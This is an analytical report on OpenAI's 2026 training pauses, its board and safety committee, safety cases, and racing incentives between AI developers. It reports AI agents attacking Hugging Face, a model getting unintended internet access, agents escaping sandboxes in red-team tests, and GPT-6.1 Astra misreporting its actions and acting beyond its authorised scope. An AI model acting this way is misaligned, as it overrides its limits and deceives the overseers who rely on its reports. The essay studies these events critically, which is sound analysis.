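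The evidence that ended the pause is less clear. OpenAI restarted the large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, many of which it described in general terms. But it did not publish a result that was required before the restart, so outsiders can't tell whether 28 August was the day the evidence became good enough or just the day the engineers finished their work.

OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In September, however, it wrote that it had acted after the incident, and cited the pause as proof that it keeps its promise to slow down or stop when continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. The sequence of events suggests that the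 breach was a major reason for the pause, although early signs that Astra might be Critical gave OpenAI another reason.

### Eleven days in September

On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access that OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models. This pause was shorter than the summer one but broader, since it also covered evaluations.

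During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and some succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses, so the repair also protected people outside the company. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

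OpenAI handled the end of this pause better than the one in August, because it had actively looked for reasons not to restart. But it reported only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort. It also designed the exercise and judged the outcome itself. In one lasting change, OpenAI wrote in November that it considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access.

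The company announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival deciding whether to slow down as well, or an official deciding whether to intervene, could have spent most of October believing that OpenAI's training was still paused.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while training was paused, it became known that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company described this as a separate case because the model was not among those whose training it had paused. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and less reliable at staying within its authorised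 scope. It would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

OpenAI hoped to train again from the same base model, the version that exists before reinforcement learning. Sam Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

Altman's explanation is plausible, and it makes the decision weaker evidence that OpenAI made a sacrifice. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own actions, so caution was largely in OpenAI's commercial interest. GPT-6 Astra was also less than a month old, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 models in November, so customers did not have to wait long for something newer. Even so, the decision is the best example from 2026 of testing working as intended. Researchers found a problem before release, before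 it could harm customers, and the company gave specific reasons for its decision.

### What the pauses cost and what outsiders could check

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not give a total. The only figure it published was for monitoring, which adds about 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. OpenAI does not plan to bill customers for the extra compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The spokesperson quoted by Fortune said that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause and partly because OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe.

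Even a pause of a few weeks matters when a developer's lead is short. If the best closed models are about four months ahead of open-weight ones, as Epoch AI estimated, a two-week pause uses up more than a tenth of that lead. OpenAI may have had no lead over closed rivals such as Anthropic.

Outsiders could confirm little of this, because they could see when models came out but not which training runs had stopped. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the White House knew OpenAI planned to delay Astra because the company had volunteered the information. OpenAI has also warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Those organisations can perhaps compare its account with their own records, but only for their own systems.

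METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had unusual access to OpenAI's internal systems and examined them most closely. On 22 October they reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in those systems. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Safety cases as a condition for training

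On the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out, OpenAI wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier RL run continues, and that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case.

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other industries had usually relied on rules about how to design a product. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could obey every rule without thinking through how its own system might fail, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). A safety case requires the company to argue that its system is safe, and the system is presumed unsafe until that argument is convincing. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent body reviews it, and a board or regulator makes the decision. Aviation, defence and makers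 of self-driving cars have since adopted safety cases.

A safety case has four parts: an objective, such as keeping a risk below a certain level; an argument that the system meets it; evidence for each step of the argument; and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access to the system and which safeguards are running. If those conditions change, the developer has to revise the case.

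Buhl and colleagues use an example in which an AI model's chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million per year. Testing alone could not show this. If a system runs for n years without such an event, the true yearly rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Someone would have to watch the system for 30 million years without such an event to bring that limit down to one in ten million. Any argument that the system meets the objective therefore has to rely on an understanding of why it is safe, for instance because it lacks some ability or because several independent safeguards would all have to fail.

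AI developers often don't have that understanding. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of much more dangerous models. OpenAI made a similar admission in its September post, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star".

OpenAI proposed that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case for each training run, and that any of them could veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The executives in charge of training would answer for the safety case, which would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The company should be able to trace what it had used a misaligned model for, such as producing training data for other models, so that it could undo the effects.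 Developers should track whether models can detect that they are being tested, and decide in advance how much of this ability should block a run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

These would be improvements, particularly the blocking levels, because a company that sets them beforehand finds it harder to explain away a bad result. But all the reviewers work for the company that wants to do the training. It is also unclear how many runs need a safety case. The post referred to any frontier RL run, while Altman said in September that OpenAI writes safety cases before runs it expects "to significantly increase capability", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. If OpenAI follows Altman's version, a run that it wrongly expects to be minor needs no safety case. Before the July breach,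 OpenAI similarly underestimated what its model could do.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) supports safety cases for AI but is also the most thorough criticism of them. It argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name and reputation of safety cases without much of the method. Engineers in established industries begin a safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until they take the system out of service. Most proposed safety cases for AI begin only after training, and argue that a model is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines, by contrast, are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout their development. Manufacturers test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but that test is only one step in a long argument that the engine is safe.

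If people get this wrong, they produce what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision the company has already made. Feakins and colleagues don't accuse AI researchers of intending this, and they consider much of the testing rigorous. They want developers to consider risk earlier, for example when choosing training data or deciding whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to follow.

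Feakins and colleagues were criticizing earlier proposals, including the one by Buhl and colleagues. OpenAI's guidelines address part of the criticism because they apply to training, but they cover only RL, not pre-training or the later use of the model. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing safety cases by stage in this way, because decisions at one stage affect the dangers at another. A model that learned something dangerous in pre-training brings it into RL, and how much this matters depends on what the company later lets the model do.

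There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, even in the industries that have used them for decades, and this is a problem for both sides. Buhl and colleagues note that practitioners mostly consider them effective. But their effect is hard to measure because disasters are rare, so copying the traditional method more closely might or might not help. For a company under OpenAI's financial pressure, paper safety seems the more immediate danger. The most convincing sign that OpenAI had avoided it would be a manager vetoing a training run after reading the safety case.

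### Anthropic's planned delay

When OpenAI announced its summer pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web. Anthropic has since postponed the pre-training of its next model to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, this delay affects a run that had not yet begun. Anthropic wants to use the time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. It has moved more than 100 additional employees to this kind of work and reports fixing over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

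InfoCom reports that Anthropic says it made the decision independently of any security incident. Anthropic announced the delay while it was under way and gave a purpose and a provisional end date, so outsiders can see whether the company keeps to its plan. But they can't check whether the security and alignment work has succeeded, and Anthropic alone will decide whether it is satisfied. Customers can still use existing models during the delay, as they could during OpenAI's August pause.

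Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Dario Amodei wants the law to require for significantly more capable models. Competition is one likely reason, and Amodei has argued that voluntary action by individual companies will not be enough.

### Restraint before and after an accident

People who trust self-restraint can point out that OpenAI held back on its own more than once. No law forced it to pause training, and it accepted delays while it was short of money and under pressure from investors. In September it found real flaws and repaired them before restarting. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, an online discussion of the August pause, quotes Altman as writing that the whole field would eventually have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally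 in the meantime".

Sceptics reply that OpenAI stopped training only after its models had got out of control, and that it restarted when it chose to. They are right about July and September, though GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay are counterexamples to the claim that companies act only after an accident. The sceptics' case is also supported by the timing of the September incident, which happened 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under stricter requirements. The evidence that satisfied the company in August was not enough to ensure that its research models stayed off the internet. In OpenAI's defence, the access was limited, the company reported that it had contained the incident, and it responded by stopping more work than before. OpenAI seems to be learning from its mistakes, but only after incidents involving live systems.

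The benefit of the pauses is hard to estimate because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Most plausibly, they reduced the risk from OpenAI's own models for a few weeks and left the company with better defences. They did not keep AI below any particular level of ability, and Altman has not claimed that they should. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," he wrote in September, adding that progress had been rapid and would remain so.

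## Who inside OpenAI can stop a project

Either OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or the nonprofit board above him could have ordered the training pause of summer 2026 alone. The board answers to no shareholder because OpenAI's founders wanted someone other than investors to have the final say. It made its boldest use of that power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but he returned within five days. OpenAI has since reorganised, and two state governments have made it promise not to consider profit in safety decisions.

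### The design of 2019

OpenAI was purely a nonprofit until 2019. A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose and may not take a share of its earnings, and a state's attorney general can sue them if they break these rules. According to Bizz Buzz, if a nonprofit owns a business, outside investors can share in the profits but typically get no seat on the board and no vote on its members.

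OpenAI used this arrangement when it set up a for-profit arm to pay for compute. The nonprofit's board controlled both organizations. The board could legally dismiss the chief executive, turn down a contract or close a project without asking the investors or proving that anyone had done wrong. OpenAI warned investors in the arm's founding documents that the arm's duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the arm, and those who did could not vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

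OpenAI capped early investors' profits at 100 times their stake, and any profit above that would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The cap gave nobody the power to stop a project, but it was supposed to give investors less reason to resist stopping one, since those who had reached the cap would gain nothing from a further, riskier project. Investors below the cap still lost money from every delay.

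### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In a statement, they said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but they gave no examples. Greg Brockman, who lost his position as chairman, resigned the same day.

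Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and learned of Altman's dismissal only just before the public did. By Monday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered Altman and Brockman a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

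The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. A law firm that reviewed the episode concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required his removal, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. But the directors depended on people and resources they did not control. The employees knew how to build the models and could work elsewhere. They were also about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had a licence to its technology. Nadella said in an interview the week of the dismissal that Microsoft had the people, the compute, the data and the rights to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

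The directors' power to fire Altman did not let them stop the research. If they had held out, they might have kept control of a company with hardly any staff while its former employees did the same work at Microsoft, under a board with ordinary duties to shareholders.

The directors also weakened their own position by telling employees almost nothing about their reasons, and their first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, sided with Altman. More of the staff might have supported the board if it could have pointed to a specific danger. According to OpenAI's summary, the law firm found that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. Toner disputed that distinction in 2024, saying that Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Former directors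 gave evidence about the decision again in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, as reported in SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*.

The episode is therefore weaker evidence of how employees would react to a narrower order, such as one requiring another month of testing. Employees who would resign over the loss of a popular chief executive might accept that order without much complaint.

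### The restructuring of October 2025

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider the public as well as the shareholders. The Fletcher School points out that the directors decide how to weigh those interests. Under Delaware's corporation law, only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a private company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares.

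OpenAI's first recapitalization plan would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI (2025) announced a new plan in which the nonprofit kept control. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent ten days after that announcement, the company accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions". The attorneys general of California and Delaware had both been reviewing the transaction, and they had more leverage than the petitioners because they could have gone to court to block it.

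They let a revised deal go ahead in October. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, with no caps on returns. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and will get more if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*.

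| Holder | Stake in October 2025 | Power over OpenAI Group |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% | Appoints every director, can remove directors, must approve any change to the mission |
| Microsoft | About 27% | Appoints no directors, but is a major supplier of compute and has rights to OpenAI's research |
| Staff and other investors | About 47% | Appoint no directors |

The Foundation owns only a quarter of OpenAI Group's shares but controls the company through its Class N stock, which carries the sole right to appoint directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets out this right and most of the other conditions. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with some exceptions for acquisitions, create other shares that can vote on directors. The Foundation must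 also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any serious reduction in its own rights. The attorney general cannot veto these changes but has time to go to court.

The most important condition is that, on safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This is much stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh one interest against another. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a court in San Francisco would settle any dispute about it.

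Some critics think that this control is only formal. Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it was "illusory" because there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed, so his point largely stands. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, called the result a substantial improvement on it but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The coalition noted that the Foundation's right to remove directors is not exclusive. Shareholders might therefore be able to remove a director whom the Foundation wants to keep, though they could not choose the replacement. The Foundation's board can also give up its Class N shares.

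Others worried about the mission itself. In November 2025 OpenAI released a tax filing whose mission statement omitted the word "safely", according to Fortune (2026). Every earlier filing had included it. The change looks bad but probably has little legal effect, because the memorandum refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not the one in its tax returns.

The deal changed OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft, which had mattered so much in 2023. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud supplier, so a dispute with Microsoft alone would now be less dangerous for OpenAI. But OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025). If the Foundation's board tried to shut down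 a line of research, Microsoft might still be able to continue it.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

The directors on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) have the most specific power to stop a project. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September, OpenAI made the committee independent and gave it the power to delay releases, as Tweakers reported in *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Altman left the committee that month.

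Under the memorandum, the SSC belongs to the Foundation, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets the risk thresholds in the company's Preparedness Framework, under which staff advise and the chief executive decides. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group but can attend all its board meetings.

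In November 2025, Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, citing confidentiality, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Under oath at the Musk trial the following May, he said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, notes that the public still does not know when or why these delays happened.

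This is the best evidence that the SSC's power is real. It does not prove that the power would hold in a serious conflict, because a company can easily agree to a short delay that its own engineers also want. OpenAI may not have resisted because it respects the committee, or because the committee has not yet asked for a major sacrifice.

No public account shows the SSC formally halting a release after Kolter's testimony. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems explained the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* does not mention the SSC, though members may have been involved without OpenAI saying so. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, drawing on TechCrunch, reported that the SSC had the final say on releasing models such as GPT-6 Astra, and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents.

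The breach of Hugging Face exposed a different limitation, which is that the part-time directors on the SSC could hardly stop tests they had not been told about. On 27 June, weeks before OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked another company, its responders traced suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. Outsiders do not know whether anyone had told the committee about the tests. OpenAI (2026) said afterwards that the SSC was overseeing its review of the incident.

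It is also unclear whether the SSC could have ordered a halt. The memorandum lets it oversee "model development and deployment" and require measures up to and including halting a release, but does not mention halting a training run or a test. Read broadly, the SSC's approval right over safety and security would cover both. The contract that would settle the question is not public.

The committee may also lack staff. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had staff to support oversight of the business, although OpenAI Group must provide, free of charge, the resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board has the final say on what those are. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said OpenAI Group "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, so one shouldn't read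 too much into his answer. But a nonprofit that relies on the business for information will have trouble finding out what the business has missed.

The two boards have almost the same members. If a majority of the Foundation's directors wanted to overrule OpenAI Group, most of them would be overruling a board they also sit on. In July 2026 the company appointed two more directors to both boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both run companies that are customers of OpenAI. The memorandum requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but lets that board decide who counts as independent.

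In September the Foundation added a director more likely to object, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. He also sits on the SSC and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings without a vote, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year to have a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and his appointment seems to satisfy them. However, the memorandum uses the term "current" director, which read strictly would mean someone already on the board in 2025.

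In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wrote that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results that they can verify. Christiano also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models. Because of his appointment to the board, he will stay out of all model evaluations there and anything to do with OpenAI.

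### Employees as a check

Employees see problems before any director does. In 2023 they also showed that together they could overturn the board's decision to remove their chief executive. But they had a financial reason to want him back, as well as any loyalty they felt. Researchers who want to slow the company down have had less success.

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, over four years. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people, that the team never came close to receiving the promised share.

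OpenAI moved the researchers to other teams, and spreading safety work across the company may have been reasonable. But the promise of compute still shows that a budget commitment is worth little if nobody can enforce it. A team leader who didn't get the compute could complain to the executives who had withheld it, or resign.

In May 2024 Vox revealed that employees leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released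 former employees from the agreements. The threat may have silenced people even if the company never carried it out, but outsiders can't know how many.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them did not involve breaking the law. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. The last request was the hardest for companies to accept, because employees would decide for themselves when the other routes had failed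 and might reveal trade secrets or security details by mistake.

California law now meets part of these demands. Since January 2026, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has barred developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Employees can report the danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and share those reports with their directors at least once a quarter.

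The act protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who noticed something alarming while working on an unrelated product might not qualify, and the economists who complained that OpenAI was burying their findings might not either. The act also doesn't protect people who go to journalists. A federal bill that senators introduced in May 2025 would cover more people, including contractors. Even the best protection only helps an engineer report a dangerous training run, and a director or an official still has to stop it. A quarterly report to the board would have been far too slow for the attack on Hugging Face.

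### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, asked a federal court to take steps the attorneys general had declined to take: undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the case (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

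The deadlines required any harm to have occurred after August 2021 for the first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury decided that Musk's complaints concerned earlier events. OpenAI also argued that Musk had never made his gifts conditional on its remaining a nonprofit, had himself pressed for a for-profit company and was now trying to sabotage a competitor.

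Musk complained that the court had decided on "a calendar technicality", and he is right that it never ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity. The judgment therefore left the Foundation's control unchanged, without confirming that the restructuring was proper. Musk announced an appeal. International Business Times described a different appeal in July, by his company xAI in a dispute over trade secrets.

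A victory for Musk would have removed OpenAI's leadership at the request of a man who runs a competing AI developer, and would not necessarily have made the company more careful. But the failure of the case shows how few people can enforce a nonprofit's mission. Ordinary members of the public generally cannot sue, and even a major donor may sue too late, so enforcement is left to the attorneys general. They can use the memorandum, but they rely heavily on OpenAI for information about what it is doing.

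### A stock-market listing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It had not chosen a date, and said that some things it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company, according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026). In September Altman said the company would not rush, Estrada reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026). Brockman said on 4 November that OpenAI would probably be ready in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (2026). By December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027 and had lowered its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion after investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027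 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. New shareholders could own most of the company and still have no say in appointing directors, if the Class N shares keep their rights. Those rights are the first thing to look for when OpenAI publishes its prospectus. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the SSC's contract will both survive. The company would need the agreement of the Foundation's board to weaken either one. The attorneys general would also get 21 days' notice of any material reduction in the Class N rights, and advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority.

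The pressure on the directors would still grow. If the SSC blocked an important release, the share price might fall within minutes, reducing the savings of thousands of employees. The Foundation's stake is worth close to $200 billion, so a 10% fall would also take nearly $20 billion from the sum it hopes to spend on curing diseases and its other causes. The rule that directors may consider only the mission forbids them to protect shareholders' profits, but a director could sincerely believe that the Foundation's grants are part of the mission.

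Listing on a stock exchange would help oversight in some ways. OpenAI would have to disclose far more about its governance, and probably about serious incidents that affected its business. Shareholders could also sue much more easily over the balance between profit and public benefit. Under Delaware law, they need 2% of the shares to bring such a suit against an unlisted company, which would be worth $25 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In a listed company, they need only $2 million worth. However, shareholders who sued would not necessarily want more caution.

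### Whether safety needs this much capital

OpenAI defends all these changes by saying that it cannot carry out its mission without enormous sums. In 2024 it wrote that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors on this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It argues that if it could not raise the money, less careful developers would build the most capable models, and its nonprofit would control a company that no longer mattered.

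Good evidence supports the claim about investors. When the Japanese group SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment, it kept the right to halve the amount if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The business has also made the nonprofit rich. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified at the trial that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, which had created about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit.

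Critics answer that the nonprofit should be judged by its control of the business, which was its main job, rather than by the size of its fortune. Not For Private Gain considers oversight the Foundation's most important and least visible function. It also criticizes the end of the caps, which limited investors' influence in a future where OpenAI became exceptionally powerful. Under the old structure, most of the profit would then have gone to the nonprofit. Now the Foundation gets roughly a quarter, plus any extra shares it has earned. The new structure is probably better for the Foundation if OpenAI is an ordinary success and worse if AI transforms the economy, which is the outcome OpenAI says it is preparing for.

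The critics have not fully explained how to pay for frontier research, which requires compute that no charity could afford. A safety team without access to frontier models would also have trouble studying them. But raising capital makes a project harder to stop, and OpenAI's losses have left it dependent on new investors. The directors have a clearer legal right to halt a release than they had in 2023, but the company is less able to absorb the financial losses that a halt could cause.

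## Agreements between AI developers

When OpenAI pauses alone, its rivals can use the time to get ahead. If all the leading developers accepted the same delay, none would fall behind the others, and each would find it easier to pause. Since 2023 they have made many shared promises, mostly to governments, about testing, security and disclosure. In September 2026 the heads of several companies went further and called for a shared limit on how fast they develop AI.

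### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to work out how much safety competing developers would give up. In its model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' safety levels don't affect the outcome, because those teams never finish their AIs.

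Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − D, so overtaking is worth at most s − D to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower values that success at 1 − e. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

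s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1. This matches the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to overtake, and winning would then be worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). If the lead is 0.4, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Halving the enmity would have the same effect as doubling the lead, so rivals could also reduce the danger by sharing profits or merging.

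The paper also covers races with more teams and races in which teams know less about each other. The table gives the chance of disaster according to the paper's formulas, assuming each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
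| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity make these races more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information also makes them more dangerous, and that the safest race is one in which no team knows even its own capability. Real companies have at least a rough idea of their own capabilities, and in that case telling rivals about them can reduce the risk if enmity is moderate, as the rows for an enmity of 0.5 show. This is a modest argument for publishing measurements of progress, as OpenAI has begun to do.

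The percentages only illustrate the incentives, since nobody can measure a company's enmity or score its precautions from 0 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged leaving out uncertainty about rivals' capabilities, differences in enmity between pairs of teams, and changes during the race. Commenters in *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that developers may need some safety work to make a system useful at all. In the model, only the winner's finished AI can do harm, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a company that was still testing its models.

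### Why rivals might keep an agreement

In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, both teams would gain by agreeing to take full precautions. The leader would still win, because both would be equally careful, and its chance of success would rise from 40% to 100%. The follower's expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, the value it places on its rival's success.

But once the leader takes full precautions, the follower can win by reducing its own safety to just under 0.8, and winning this way is worth almost 0.8 to it. It therefore has a reason to sign the agreement and then break it. Inspectors would not remove that reason if they only made the follower comply after catching it, because it would have lost nothing by trying. If they caught cheating half the time, deterring it would also require a penalty worth at least 0.3 to the follower.

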